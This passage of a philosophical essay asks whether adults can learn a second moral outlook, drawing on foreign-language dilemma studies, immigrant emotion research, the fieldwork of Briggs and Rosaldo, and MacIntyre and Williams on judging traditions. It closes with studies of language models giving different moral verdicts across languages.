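A foreign language might also make people think harder. Some participants in Costa's second experiment took a short test of logical reasoning, and 60 per cent of those working in a foreign language solved at least one of the three problems, compared with 47 per cent of the others. But in 2017 Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues used a method that measures concern for outcomes separately from reluctance to break moral rules, and found that a foreign language weakened the reluctance without strengthening the concern. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* similarly argues that the effect comes from the effort of processing the language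 and having fewer resources for expressing oneself in it.

Geipel and colleagues suggest instead that people have less access to moral and social norms in a foreign language. Children mostly learn these norms from conversations in their native language, so people may recall them more easily in that language. In further stories, using a foreign language changed people's judgments when the proposed action broke a norm. This explanation matters most for moral learning because it implies that people's grasp of a rule is partly tied to the language they learned it in. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody has observed the norms failing to come to mind.

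### A small effect that seems to fade

Later work suggests that Costa's second experiment gave an unusually large result. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found an average difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference was somewhat larger for cases like the footbridge, but there was no reliable effect in stories about everyday moral conduct. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the effect in another meta-analysis as very small even for dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*, gave 14 carefully matched dilemmas to 255 Chinese speakers of English and found no effect of language.

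If the effect comes from being less at ease in a foreign language, it should shrink as people improve. In Costa's second experiment, the gap was 32 percentage points for people who rated their foreign language below average and 20 points for the rest. Meta-analyses differ on whether this holds generally. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found a weaker effect among people who said they read the language well. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference across 38 moral experiments, though the similarity of the two languages did.

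Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. Most studies ask people to rate their own proficiency, on scales that vary between studies, and a meta-analysis that averages all language skills may miss the skill the task requires. When they sorted 57 experiments by proficiency, nearly 85 per cent of those with intermediate speakers showed the effect in dilemmas like the footbridge, but only about half of those with highly proficient speakers did. Poor understanding could partly explain this difference. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) studied Russian speakers in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* and concluded that both proficiency and comprehension matter.

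There is less evidence about people who live among speakers of the language. Costa's second experiment excluded native Spanish speakers who had spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country, the people who most resemble MacIntyre's learner. Tytus and Čavar (2018), in *Moral judgement and foreign language effect*, proposed that the effect might disappear once a foreign language becomes a second language, and Hou and colleagues list that study among those that did not find the effect. The effect probably fades with immersion, but few studies have directly compared immersed speakers with classroom learners.

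### Where the phrase-book comparison breaks down

Someone who reads the footbridge dilemma in halting Spanish may seem to have only phrase-book competence. She understands every sentence and passes the comprehension check, but finds the story less vivid than she would in her native language. If she moved to Madrid and the difference disappeared, she would seem to have gone some way towards acquiring a second first language.

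The comparison fails in an important respect, because nobody in these experiments is learning a foreign morality. If reading in Spanish gave people some of the moral outlook of Spanish speakers, then the judgments of English speakers using Spanish and Spanish speakers using English should shift in opposite directions. But both groups became more willing to push the man off the footbridge. The experiments therefore show people being less guided by the morality they already have. A student with excellent Chinese might judge the case exactly as she does in English and know nothing about *li*.

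Regional languages are another difficulty. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* reports in its title that they have an effect similar to that of foreign languages. Yet many Italians who speak Venetian learned it at home as children and don't have to translate it. They may associate it with family and friends, and standard Italian with school, church and the law. If so, the effect depends on where people use a language and what they discuss in it, as well as on whether they have to translate. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* likewise finds that language dominance affects the judgments of people who have spoken two languages since childhood.

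### Pride, embarrassment and applause

Research on immigrants comes closer to MacIntyre's question, because immigrants have to live with an unfamiliar outlook. Jozefien De Leersnyder, Batja Mesquita and colleagues study what they call emotional acculturation, in which immigrants' emotions come to resemble those usual in the new country. Such a change matters for a morality like *li*, which requires mourners to actually feel grief.

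Researchers measure patterns of emotion because single emotions can be misleading. *Feeling right is feeling good* gives the example of two students who receive applause. Both the European American and the Belgian feel pride most strongly, but the Belgian is also embarrassed. In a typical study, people recall a recent situation of a certain kind and rate how strongly they felt each emotion on a list. The researchers average the majority group's ratings for that kind of situation, then calculate how closely each immigrant's pattern correlates with that average. An immigrant who felt only pride at the applause would fit the Belgian pattern less well than one who felt both emotions, even if the two were equally proud.

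Members of minorities consistently fit the majority's emotional pattern less well than members of the majority. In *Where Do My Emotions Belong?* (2011), De Leersnyder, Mesquita and Heejung Kim studied Korean immigrants in the United States and Turkish immigrants in Belgium. Immigrants with more exposure to the new country and more contact with its people fitted better. How much they wanted to adopt the new culture did not predict their fit. This supports MacIntyre's view that an outsider learns by joining in, but the cause may run the other way, since people who already react as their neighbours do may find it easier to befriend them.

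Contact may not be enough if it goes badly. According to *Feeling 'Right' When You Feel Accepted*, immigrants' emotions may not fit the new culture at first but can come to fit it under the right circumstances, and the title names feeling accepted as one of them. This would make sense, because someone whose neighbours avoid them gets little practice or correction.

Immigrants' language and emotions can also change separately. In *Cultural fit in emotion versus language*, Şencan, Mesquita and Hoemann (2025) asked 100 Dutch-speaking Belgians and 100 Turkish migrants to describe four emotional situations and rate what they had felt. They then measured how closely each migrant's word choice and pattern of emotions resembled the Belgians'. Migrants who described situations much as Belgians did had not necessarily reported similar feelings, or vice versa. A learner's fluent descriptions are therefore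 not enough to show that she has come to feel as her teachers do.

Matching a community's average emotional pattern falls well short of acquiring a second moral outlook. Two people may both feel angry when a colleague takes the credit for their work, one because it is unfair and the other because it dishonours her family. Their emotional patterns could match almost perfectly even if they disagreed about what the colleague should do next. The average is also a strange standard for moral understanding, since the people a community most admires may feel quite differently from everyone else.

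### People who shift between two cultures

Some people seem to have two outlooks and switch between them depending on the situation. Ying-yi Hong, Michael Morris and colleagues tested this with Chinese students in Hong Kong in *Multicultural Minds* (2000). They showed some students American images, such as Superman, and others Chinese images, such as the Great Wall. All the students then saw a picture of a fish swimming ahead of a group and explained why it was in front. Students who had seen Chinese images were more likely to explain its behaviour by pointing to the other fish, for example by saying they were chasing it. Those who had seen American images gave relatively more weight to the fish's own character or wishes.

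Only some bicultural people shift in this way. Verónica Benet-Martínez and colleagues found in 2002 that Chinese Americans who regarded their two cultures as compatible moved towards the culture whose images they saw, while those who felt the two conflicted moved away from it. A person who has learned two outlooks may therefore resist the one others expect of her.

These experiments show at most that one person can have two habits of explanation, and how someone explains the behaviour of a fish is only distantly related to how they judge a neighbour. Other psychologists have had trouble repeating many results that depend on showing people a few images beforehand. More importantly, most of the people in these studies had encountered both cultures while growing up, so, like MacIntyre's bilingual in Ireland, they are not evidence of whether someone who starts at thirty can acquire a second outlook.

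### Jean Briggs among the Utku

In 1963 Briggs, an American anthropologist in her thirties, went to live for about seventeen months with the Utku, a few Inuit families near the mouth of the Back River in the Canadian Arctic. Inuttiaq and his wife Allaq adopted her as a daughter, and she lived in their tent and snow house, learned the language and tried to be useful. Her book *Never in Anger* (1970) is partly about how badly this went.

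The Utku hardly ever showed anger, and they disapproved of feeling it. They explained this through *ihuma*, which means mind, reason and good sense. Small children had little *ihuma*, so adults expected them to scream and did not take it very seriously. An adult who lost her temper was behaving like a child. Briggs was not especially bad-tempered by American standards, but she sulked when she was cold or wanted to be alone, and she sometimes snapped at people. The Utku noticed outbursts that her friends at home would have forgotten within an hour.

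The crisis came when a party of white sportsmen arrived to fish. The Utku had two usable canoes, which they needed for their own fishing. The visitors borrowed one, damaged it and asked for the other. Briggs, who was interpreting, angrily told their guide what losing a canoe would mean to these families, and said that the owner did not want to lend the second one. Inuttiaq told her to let the man have what he wanted.

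For roughly three months afterwards, the Utku avoided Briggs. They stayed polite and made sure she had food, but few people came to her tent, and it took her some time to realise what was happening. The Utku became warm to her again when an Inuit friend in another settlement wrote to them to explain that she had been angry on their behalf.

Briggs had long known that the Utku disapproved of anger. Perhaps she knew that this outburst would be wrong too and could not stop herself, in which case she understood the rule but had not acquired the reactions that make it easy to keep. Or she may have felt, without quite thinking it, that anger at people who were exploiting her hosts was different. Many Americans would consider it a fault *not* to be angry in that situation. If so, she had learned how the Utku judged the usual cases, such as sulking and snapping, but failed to "go on and go further"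 when she met a new one.

The Utku could apparently understand Briggs's motive once someone they trusted had explained it in the letter, even though they would not have admired it in one another. They had learned something about her morality without living in America. By the time she wrote the book, Briggs could explain to American readers why her behaviour had been so offensive. She had learned enough to see herself as the Utku saw her, though she had not learned to be the kind of person they would have wanted as a daughter.

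### Renato Rosaldo and a word for rage

The American anthropologist Renato Rosaldo and his wife Michelle, also an American anthropologist, lived among the Ilongot of the northern Philippines for thirty months, in 1967–69 and 1974. Older Ilongot men had taken part in headhunting. They said a grieving man feels *liget*, a kind of rage or energy, and wants to kill someone and throw the head away, along with the burden of his grief.

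Michigan Public (2017) describes a gathering where the couple played a tape of a much-loved man who had recently died. The room went quiet and the men looked furious. They told Rosaldo that the voice made their hearts feel *liget* and want to take a head. He could see that they meant it, but for him defining the word was "like trying to describe the color blue without ever seeing it".

Rosaldo thought at first that there must be more to headhunting than the Ilongot had told him. In *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage* (1989), he recalls suggesting to an older man that one death might cancel out another, as in an exchange. The man considered this and replied that the Ilongot did not think so. They thought, as they had already told Rosaldo, that grief makes people angry and that taking a head lets them get rid of the anger. Rosaldo wrote this down and kept looking for a better explanation.

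In October 1981 the couple went to another part of the northern Philippines to start new fieldwork. The day after they arrived, Michelle lost her footing on a cliff path and fell about sixty feet into a swollen river. When Rosaldo found her body he was enraged, partly with her for leaving him. He concluded that he had not understood the force of what the Ilongot had told him until then, about fourteen years after he first heard it. He later collected his poems about that day in *The Day of Shelly's Death* (2013).

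### What the bereavement taught him

Rosaldo's story seems to count against Geertz's view that an anthropologist can do without empathy, and to support the claim that a learner needs to share the experiences a moral tradition deals with. By 1981 he had nearly everything else that could have helped. He spoke the language, he had lived with the Ilongot for years, and they had explained themselves repeatedly. He also had his wife's book about Ilongot ideas of the self and emotion, which Strathern describes in *Taking heads* as essentially a translation of what the Ilongot say and do. Yet he felt something was missing, and his own grief seemed to supply it.

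But it isn't clear what he could do afterwards that he could not have done before. In 1980 he could already have predicted that a recording of a dead friend would arouse *liget* and that the men would talk about taking a head. He does not report a case that he would once have misjudged and now judged correctly. He does report that he stopped looking for a hidden meaning and began to believe what people had told him. This was an improvement, because the search had been leading him away from the truth, but a more trusting listener might have made it without losing anyone.

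Rosaldo's new confidence is not good evidence by itself. Another widower might have felt mostly numbness or guilt. Had it been guilt, he might have gone back to his notes and been just as certain that Ilongot rage was really guilt, and he would have been wrong. A better reason to trust Rosaldo than the strength of his feeling is that it agreed with what the Ilongot had told him.

Bereavement also did not teach him everything. His brother had died in 1970, and he says this loss gave him some insight into a parent's grief but not into the rage. After Michelle's death, he had angry fantasies about an insurance agent, but he did not want to cut off the man's head and celebrate. He describes Ilongot anger and his own as overlapping circles. He still depended on his hosts to understand what lay outside the overlap, including the idea that someone can throw grief away and the reason that doing so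 should take a human head.

If a learner *needs* to have been bereaved to understand *liget*, then many native speakers did not understand it. Ilongot children must have learned the word before most of them had lost a wife or husband, and young men wanted to take a head partly so that they would no longer be novices. They plausibly understood *liget* less fully than the bereaved did, but then an outsider could also understand it to that degree without a bereavement.

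Losing his wife probably helped Rosaldo understand *liget*, and may have been the only thing that would have convinced him. His case does not show that every outsider needs such a loss to understand it, because we have nobody to compare him with. A fair comparison would need several anthropologists with similar training, some bereaved and some not, and an Ilongot judge to decide which of them used the word correctly in cases they had not discussed before.

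### How complete adult learning is

A first upbringing does not seem to block adult learning entirely. Immigrants' emotions become more like those of their new neighbours, and Briggs came to understand a standard of conduct that would have puzzled her when she arrived. There is much less reason to think that such learning is ever complete. Adults seem to learn to describe a morality fairly well, and to predict insiders' usual judgments, before they react as insiders do. Briggs's temper suggests that some reactions hardly change, even when someone strongly wants to change them and is corrected every day.

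Her childhood may not be the reason for this. Seventeen months is a short time, and an Utku child takes much longer to learn not to lose its temper. Immigrants who arrive as adults have also usually spent less time in the new country than people of the same age who came as children. A comparison of adults and children would have to account for how long each had lived there and how warmly other people had treated them.

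None of this research directly tests whether adults can do what MacIntyre calls "going on and going further". Participants in the footbridge experiments consider a case that hardly anyone has met in life, but they have to make a choice, not use a moral word in a new way. Studies of immigrants compare emotions in situations that have already happened. Briggs and Rosaldo describe a few revealing mistakes, but only ones they noticed and chose to publish.

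A direct test would not be very hard to design. Researchers could collect new situations for a word such as *lek*, the Balinese term that Geertz compares to stage fright, and ask people whether the word applies and why. The participants would include people who grew up in Bali, people who moved there as children, and people who moved there as adults and had stayed for two, ten or thirty years. Researchers could also ask them to invent a new use of the word, perhaps a joke. Balinese judges would then assess the answers without knowing who gave them. The answers should include some from native speakers, who will not always agree with one another.

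If the judges could not pick out the adults who had lived there for thirty years, that would be strong evidence that an adult can acquire a second moral outlook as fully as someone raised with it. If the adults instead did well on situations like those they had already met but badly on unfamiliar ones, as Briggs perhaps did with the canoes, they would have learned many correct answers without yet being able to work out new ones.

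## Whether an outsider who understands a morality can also judge it

An outsider who learns as much as Jean Briggs did among the Utku can explain what a community condemns and why. It is less clear whether she can also judge that the community is wrong. If nobody fully understands a moral word without accepting the values behind it, her disagreement only shows that she has more to learn. And if each tradition has its own standards of good argument, she may understand the community's morality perfectly but have only the standards she grew up with to judge it by.

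### Grasping the point of a word

Hare and others treated a thick concept as a description with a verdict attached. On this view, "rude" picks out a certain kind of behaviour and adds that the speaker is against it. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that the two parts do not come apart. As Väyrynen reconstructs it, the argument has two premises:

1. If the parts came apart, someone could learn from the description alone which things the word applies to, without understanding the evaluation.
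2. Nobody could predict the use of the word in new cases that way.
3. So the parts do not come apart.

McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who correctly adds two up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fitted countless other rules as well as "add two". Similarly, many patterns of clothes, movements and places would fit a list of Confucius's verdicts on *li*. A visitor would predict the next verdict better if she knew that Confucius was guarding against arrogance.

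The second premise is open to doubt. Väyrynen points out that everything people call rude might share some neutral feature that nobody has identified, just as water was H2O before any chemist knew it. A patient observer might learn to track that feature without being able to name it. Väyrynen also argues, in *Shapelessness in Context*, that neutral descriptions fall short for general reasons that are not specific to evaluation. "Tall" is hard to define too, since a tall jockey would make a short basketball player, but nobody concludes that "tall" expresses a value. McDowell may therefore be wrong about what is possible in principle, but he still seems right about what a learner should do, because a student of *li* who ignored what the rites were for would be ignoring her best evidence.

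Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an outsider must see the point of a moral evaluation. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams distinguishes seeing the point of an evaluation from sharing it. He describes an observer who can follow and anticipate a people's use of a moral word, and even join in their discussions of it. To do this, she has to grasp in imagination why the word matters to them, but she need not hold their values, and the concept "may not really be" hers.

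A person can understand a morality without accepting it. Evans-Pritchard used the Zande oracle without believing in witches, and many atheists can tell which jokes a devout grandmother will find blasphemous and which merely vulgar. Acceptance may still make understanding easier, since someone who finds a value repugnant may stop trying to imagine holding it before they understand it.

### Calling a statement true without being able to make it

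Williams raises a puzzle about what his observer can say. Suppose a headman says "The boy is F", where F is one of his people's thick concepts. If the observer agrees that the statement is true, it seems she should be willing to say it herself. But she isn't, because F is not one of her concepts.

Williams answers with an example from school slang. The pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and by custom only members of the school may use the name. A visitor cannot properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but she can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. The moral case is harder because the visitor has another way to refer to the building, while the observer has no independent term for exactly the things the headman calls F and can only speak of "what they call F". Williams thinks this is enough for her to recognise that the headman is right.

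An outsider who rejects the sexual morality in which people call women chaste or unchaste objects to sorting women in this way at all. Her criticism is of the concept, so she need not accuse these people of getting their facts wrong. They may have applied the word exactly as it should be applied.

An outsider can challenge some claims more directly. Williams thinks it is hard to deny that magic, at least, involves claims about causes. Evans-Pritchard could therefore say that no witch had made the granary fall, even if the Azande had followed all their own procedures for finding one. Winch had warned against judging Zande beliefs by the standards of science, but the Azande and Evans-Pritchard were both talking about what makes things happen, so their views could conflict.

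It is less clear whether moral statements conflict in the same way. Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and never reflect on them. If we see them as trying to discover the truth about values, their judgments have wider implications, which an outsider may contradict. If we instead see their judgments as part of their way of life, those judgments imply no answer to questions they have never asked. Williams argues that on this second view they can have moral knowledge, because they apply their words carefully and withdraw a judgment when the facts turn out differently. If they start to ask whether theirs is a good way to live, they may lose the concepts, and he concludes that "reflection can destroy knowledge". Väyrynen doubts this last step, since people who give up a value may keep the concept and stop using it.

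Williams admits that the hypertraditional society is artificial and that many traditional societies do criticise themselves. The Mohists, for example, asked whether Confucian funerals were worth the expense. An outsider who asks the same question today is joining an old argument, but she still needs a standard for settling it.

### How a tradition can lose by its own standards

MacIntyre thinks an outsider can judge a morality without stepping outside all traditions. The crucial event is what he calls an epistemological crisis, in which people discover that their way of making sense of things has failed. Lutz traces the idea to a 1977 essay that begins with an example from private life, in which someone finds out that a friend or lover was not the person she took him for. She needs to learn what he is really like. She also needs to learn how she could have been so wrong, or she will have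 no reason to trust her next impression.

MacIntyre gives three requirements for resolving a crisis in a moral tradition. Its members have to solve the problem, explain why their earlier beliefs had left them open to it, and show how the solution and the explanation fit into the tradition's longer history. If they keep failing, and a rival tradition can both solve the problem and explain why they were bound to fail, then they have a reason, by their own standards, to adopt the rival.

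Nussbaum's 1989 piece in the New York Review of Books illustrates this with how Copernican astronomy replaced the older science based on Aristotle. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy put the earth at the centre and held that heavenly bodies move evenly in circles. But roughly every two years, Mars seems to stop among the stars, move backwards for some weeks and then go forwards again. Ptolemy accounted for these loops by having each planet travel round a small circle whose centre travelled round a larger one. To match the observations, he also had to let the small circle's centre move at an uneven speed, which looked even only from a point away from the middle of the large circle. Copernicus, who had learned his astronomy from this tradition, complained that such motion broke the tradition's own rule that heavenly bodies move evenly.

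In the system Copernicus published in 1543, the earth goes round the sun and regularly overtakes Mars, which then seems to move backwards, as a slower train does from the window of a faster one. This explains the loops in the planets' observed paths. It also explains why earlier astronomers had needed such complicated models, since people who think they are standing still will attribute their own motion to what they are watching. Those astronomers could appreciate this explanation while still believing in even, circular motion, as Copernicus did. Nussbaum adds that the new science could keep whatever survived scrutiny in the old, including much of Aristotle's biology.

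The new astronomy won acceptance slowly. In 1600 a competent astronomer could still ask why nobody felt the earth move and why the stars did not shift as it went round. But he could not weigh the arguments unless he understood both systems. In the older astronomy, "planet" meant a wandering star, so the sun was a planet and the earth was not, and "the earth is a planet" would have been nonsense in those terms. An astronomer who knew only the new system would have missed why uneven motion was a serious problem for the old one. MacIntyre's account of judgment therefore needs his fluent bilingual, as his account of learning does. Only she can tell that a failure is serious by the standards of the people whose theory has it, and that the rival's solution addresses the same problem.

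The comparison between astronomy and morality is imperfect because both schools of astronomers could point to where Mars was on a given night, while rival moralities may not agree on what has gone wrong. MacIntyre denies that even clear winners may claim the final truth. According to Lutz, MacIntyre complains that philosophers usually exchange one certainty for another, like Jane Austen's Emma, when they should have learned from Hamlet that their new understanding could also fail.

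### Aquinas, Aristotle and original sin

MacIntyre's chief moral example is Aquinas's use of Aristotle. Nussbaum objects that *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* never shows why the result should persuade an Aristotelian. MacIntyre gives reasons for thinking that Aquinas improved Augustine's tradition by adding Aristotle to it, but he does not explain how an Aristotelian would come to accept Augustine.

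Nussbaum finds the beginnings of an answer in his remarks on sin and authority. On his account, people's central moral experience is that they cannot live by the morality they accept, so they need restraint, which the Church can provide. Nussbaum calls the circularity of this argument "breathtaking", because an Aristotelian will describe people this way only if he already believes in original sin. Aristotle thought that human beings are naturally drawn to virtue, and that most can live well if they have enough food, affection and education and make an effort. On Aristotle's view, widespread bad conduct is evidence of bad politics.

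A defender of MacIntyre could try to start from something an Aristotelian accepts. In the *Confessions*, Augustine describes stealing pears from a neighbour's tree with his friends when he was a boy. He was not hungry, he had better pears at home, and they threw most of what they took to the pigs. Augustine concludes that he loved the wrongdoing itself. This is hard for Aristotelians to explain, because they hold that people act for the sake of something that seems good to them. If they could find nothing about the theft that seemed good to the boy, their own view would give them a reason to consider Augustine's idea of a corrupt will.

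But Aristotelians can say something about the theft. Augustine admits that he would not have stolen the pears alone, and boys commonly value excitement and their friends' approval. Even a reader who rejected Aristotle because of the pears would be far from accepting that the Pope has authority over kings, which MacIntyre also endorses. Nussbaum's charge therefore seems to succeed against MacIntyre's verdict in favour of Aquinas. It does less damage to his method, since her complaint is that he has not met his own standard.

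### Whether the test belongs to one tradition

Other critics object to the standard itself. MacIntyre denies that there is any neutral standpoint from which to compare traditions, but he proposes a test for comparing them. Lutz treats the test as a general theory of enquiry, distinct from MacIntyre's allegiance to Aquinas and Aristotle. But he also calls their tradition the best example of the theory, because its members understand its history the way the theory describes. A Daoist might question why the test gives so much weight to answering rivals, since the *Daodejing* says that sages teach without words.

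Peter Seipel has defended MacIntyre against this charge, and there is a fairly good reply to it. The test concerns problems that trouble a tradition's own members. Losing an argument may not trouble the Daoist, but he would presumably be troubled if people who practised unforced action for years became more anxious and grasping. It also matters little who invented the test if others can use it, as people outside Italy used the telescope after Galileo turned it on the sky.

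The reply works only if people accept that repeated failure counts against their beliefs. Some believers treat every unsolved problem as a test of faith. An outsider may think this unreasonable, but MacIntyre's method gives her no argument that they must accept.

Hegel offered a way to avoid this limit. In *MacIntyre and Hegel on the possibility of resolving philosophical disagreements* (2023), Tony Burns explains that Hegel saw the whole history of philosophy as one tradition, in which opposed positions each contain part of the truth and later systems combine what earlier ones had kept apart. If Hegel was right, Confucians and Aristotelians are both contributing to a view more complete than either of theirs, and someone who held it could judge them both. MacIntyre calls himself "irredeemably anti-Hegelian" because he rejects any standpoint independent of every tradition.

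Burns finds MacIntyre closer to Hegel in practice. Sometimes MacIntyre insists that people must choose between two positions. In Plato's *Gorgias*, for example, Socrates refutes Callicles only from premises that Callicles has no reason to accept. In other cases he looks for a third view that takes something from each side. He takes both approaches in a lecture on patriotism, where he says that liberal morality and patriotism are deeply incompatible but also recommends starting from the issues both sides consider important.

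Burns does not think this has to be a contradiction, since there may be two types of disagreement, one that forces a choice between two views and one that leaves room for a third. But nobody can tell in advance which type she is facing, because a dispute that looks like a forced choice may only be one in which nobody has found the third view yet. MacIntyre's opinion that untranslatability is usually temporary suggests the same. It would therefore be a mistake for the outsider to assume that she has to choose a side.

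### A gift given with one hand

In a 1991 paper that Sim summarises, MacIntyre claims that Confucians and Aristotelians have no common standard. Suppose a man gives a present but neglects to use both hands and bow. A Confucian sees that the act falls short of *li*, and so is not truly generous. MacIntyre says that this failing is "invisible to the Aristotelian", who has no word for *li*. Likewise, the Aristotelian may notice that an act does not fit the proper order of the soul in a citizen of a Greek city, while the Confucian, who lacks these ideas of soul and city, sees nothing wrong.

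Someone who has begun to learn the other moral language can see some of the faults it identifies, so "invisible" is too strong. Aristotle says that a generous person gives to the right people, in the right amount, at the right time and with pleasure. An Aristotelian who learned that a one-handed gift looks grudging to those who receive it could find fault with it on Aristotle's own terms. He might still miss part of the Confucian criticism, that a person who habitually skips the bow will not become fully humane. But he could ask whether that is true, and his own view that people acquire virtues through habit gives him a reason to take it seriously. Slingerland emphasised this similarity between the two accounts of self-cultivation.

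In reply to MacIntyre, Sim proposes a common measure based on Aristotle's categories, his list of the most general things one can say about a subject, such as its quality or its relation to something else. The categories are useful for description. Much of *li* concerns relations, such as those between host and guest or father and son, and someone who keeps this in mind is less likely to treat each person as a self-sufficient individual. But a list of categories cannot determine how much a son owes his father. A Confucian could also object that the measure comes from one of the two traditions being compared.

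David Wong's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other ways of comparing traditions, some of which make a single common measure seem less important. Thomas Kasulis suggests that what is in the foreground of one culture may be in the background of another. In the *Analects*, a good son and younger brother is unlikely to defy his superiors, and order in the family supports order in the state. Many Western thinkers have instead based political order on an agreement between equals to protect their private interests. But Hume rejected the idea of such a contract, so Western thinkers have also disagreed about this. A reader who knows both sides of that disagreement is comparing how much weight each tradition gives to views she already understands.

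The claim about sons can also fail by Confucian standards. Han Fei, a critic of the Confucians in the third century BCE, told of a man from Lu who ran away from three battles because he had an old father to look after. In the story, Confucius admires this and has the man promoted. Han Fei concluded that a good son may be a bad subject to his ruler. Confucians could not dismiss the objection as foreign, because they cared about both loyalties and had said one supported the other.

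An Aristotelian could also explain the difficulty. Aristotle begins the *Politics* by denying that a city is just a large household, so he would expect the two loyalties to conflict. MacIntyre thinks a successful rival must provide this kind of explanation. It does not yet defeat the Confucians, who could reply, for example, that Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right and not simply his father. But the two sides can evidently have this argument, and an outsider who knows both traditions could judge which side had the stronger case.

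An outsider who understands two moral traditions might still be unable to say which is better as a whole. MacIntyre's method for deciding between traditions works when one of them keeps failing at something it is trying to do. Wong doubts that this condition holds when one tradition seeks attunement to the world and the other seeks control over it. Taylor thinks that modern science gave people a better understanding of nature but a worse relation to it, and he concludes that no single argument could show that either outlook is superior.

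### Which standard a judgment needs

Outsiders can make many judgments using only the standards of the people they judge. Nussbaum describes a law in Cyme, a city in Asia Minor, under which a man prosecuting someone for murder could secure a conviction by bringing enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Aristotle, who was not from Cyme, included this among customs he called "extremely stupid". Nussbaum suggests that the citizens might themselves have given up the law because it relied on bad evidence and did not fit their other beliefs about justice. If they wanted to punish murderers and spare the innocent, Aristotle was only pointing out that their law was a poor way to do it.

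Judging claims about causes requires a standard that both sides share, but not necessarily a moral one. An outsider who denies that a couple's unwitting incest will bring disaster on a Malagasy village disagrees with the villagers about what happens in the world. If the villagers agreed with her, they might still think incest wrong, though they would lose one reason for making the whole community repair the damage.

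Ilongot headhunting is a harder case. Suppose that the men use *liget* correctly, that taking a head relieves their grief, and that none of the Ilongot see a problem. An outsider can still condemn the killing by her own standards. Fleischacker thinks people do this even when they only partly understand a culture, because they regard certain interests as the proper guide to a minimally decent life. The outsider's judgment may be sincere and well informed, but by itself it gives the Ilongot no reason to change. To claim that they are mistaken even if nothing in their outlook could lead them to see it, she needs a standard that holds for everyone. Neither learning what *liget* means nor using MacIntyre's method will give her that standard.

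Williams allows that a few moral beliefs may be universal, such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill, but he adds that they are usually vague. A bereaved Ilongot man who killed would say that he had a special reason. The people he killed had no connection to his loss, and his tradition's standards may have offered few grounds for objecting on their behalf. Their families would not have needed a universal standard to object, and if he had listened to them, he would have heard about a kind of grief he already knew.

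## Whose values an AI system should learn from many cultures

Unlike an adult learning an unfamiliar morality, a language model starts without a body, needs, a childhood or a morality it already knows. It is a computer program that learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Its developers then adjust it, partly by having people rate its answers. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use AI systems every month. Developers have to decide whose values these systems should follow, and that depends partly on whether a system can learn its users' moral languages at all.

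### What a learner without a childhood could understand

The positions on human learners lead to different predictions about an AI model. If MacIntyre and Cooper are right that words stay connected to the world through abilities people have before they can speak, a model should acquire phrase-book competence at best. It would handle the moral remarks that people often write down, but go wrong when it had to notice something for itself, because it has never seen anyone bow or been corrected by a host for bowing in the wrong place.

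Winch and Nussbaum would expect a model to have trouble for another reason: it is never hungry and will not die. In that respect it resembles the immortal who could call soldiers brave but could not see why it was brave to open a letter from the hospital. But a model has read what many frightened people wrote about such letters, while the immortal could only watch people, so the model would probably get this case right. If shared needs matter, it should do worst on experiences so familiar that nobody bothers to describe them.

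Davidson's principle of charity suggests a more hopeful prediction. If a model applied *li* correctly to new cases and gave good reasons, we could easily interpret it as understanding the word. His idea of triangulation is an obstacle, though, because a model trained only on text has never looked at an object with another person. Stout's learner, who extends a vocabulary piece by piece, needs only some overlap to start from, and text provides plenty of it.

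MacIntyre's contrast does not quite fit AI models, because a model learns English, Chinese and Arabic in the same way, from examples of how people use them. That makes it more like a bilingual child than a tourist with a phrase book, who translates into a language she already speaks. But most models learn mainly from English text, so a model might still have only one moral language of its own and translate the others into it. Researchers can look for signs of this by asking a model the same moral question in several languages.

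### The same dilemma in two languages

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model's responses to a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has known for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when the story was in English and supported them when it was in Chinese.

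The model might have understood the story differently in Chinese, or it might have reasoned differently about the same story. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues gave nine models each story in one language and told them to reason in either that language or the other. The stories were 847 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story.

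The models do not seem to reason with Chinese values when they reason in Chinese. Most became more lenient in Chinese, but on the Chinese dilemmas they were already more lenient than the human verdicts that came with the collection, so the change apparently took them further from those verdicts. The human foreign-language effect likewise does not move people towards the outlook of the language's native speakers.

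Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, compared models with people more systematically. They tested 13 fairly small, downloadable models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. On a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a separate set of Chinese dilemmas, the models agreed with the Chinese annotators slightly better when the dilemmas were in Russian than when they were in Chinese.

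Some of this may only show that small models read Hindi badly. The best model's explanations of its verdicts are more revealing. Farid and colleagues found that it appealed mainly to consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed more to duty. This is roughly what one would expect from a speaker expressing one way of thinking about morality in six languages. The evidence is indirect, though, because another AI model classified the explanations and a human expert checked only 40 of them.

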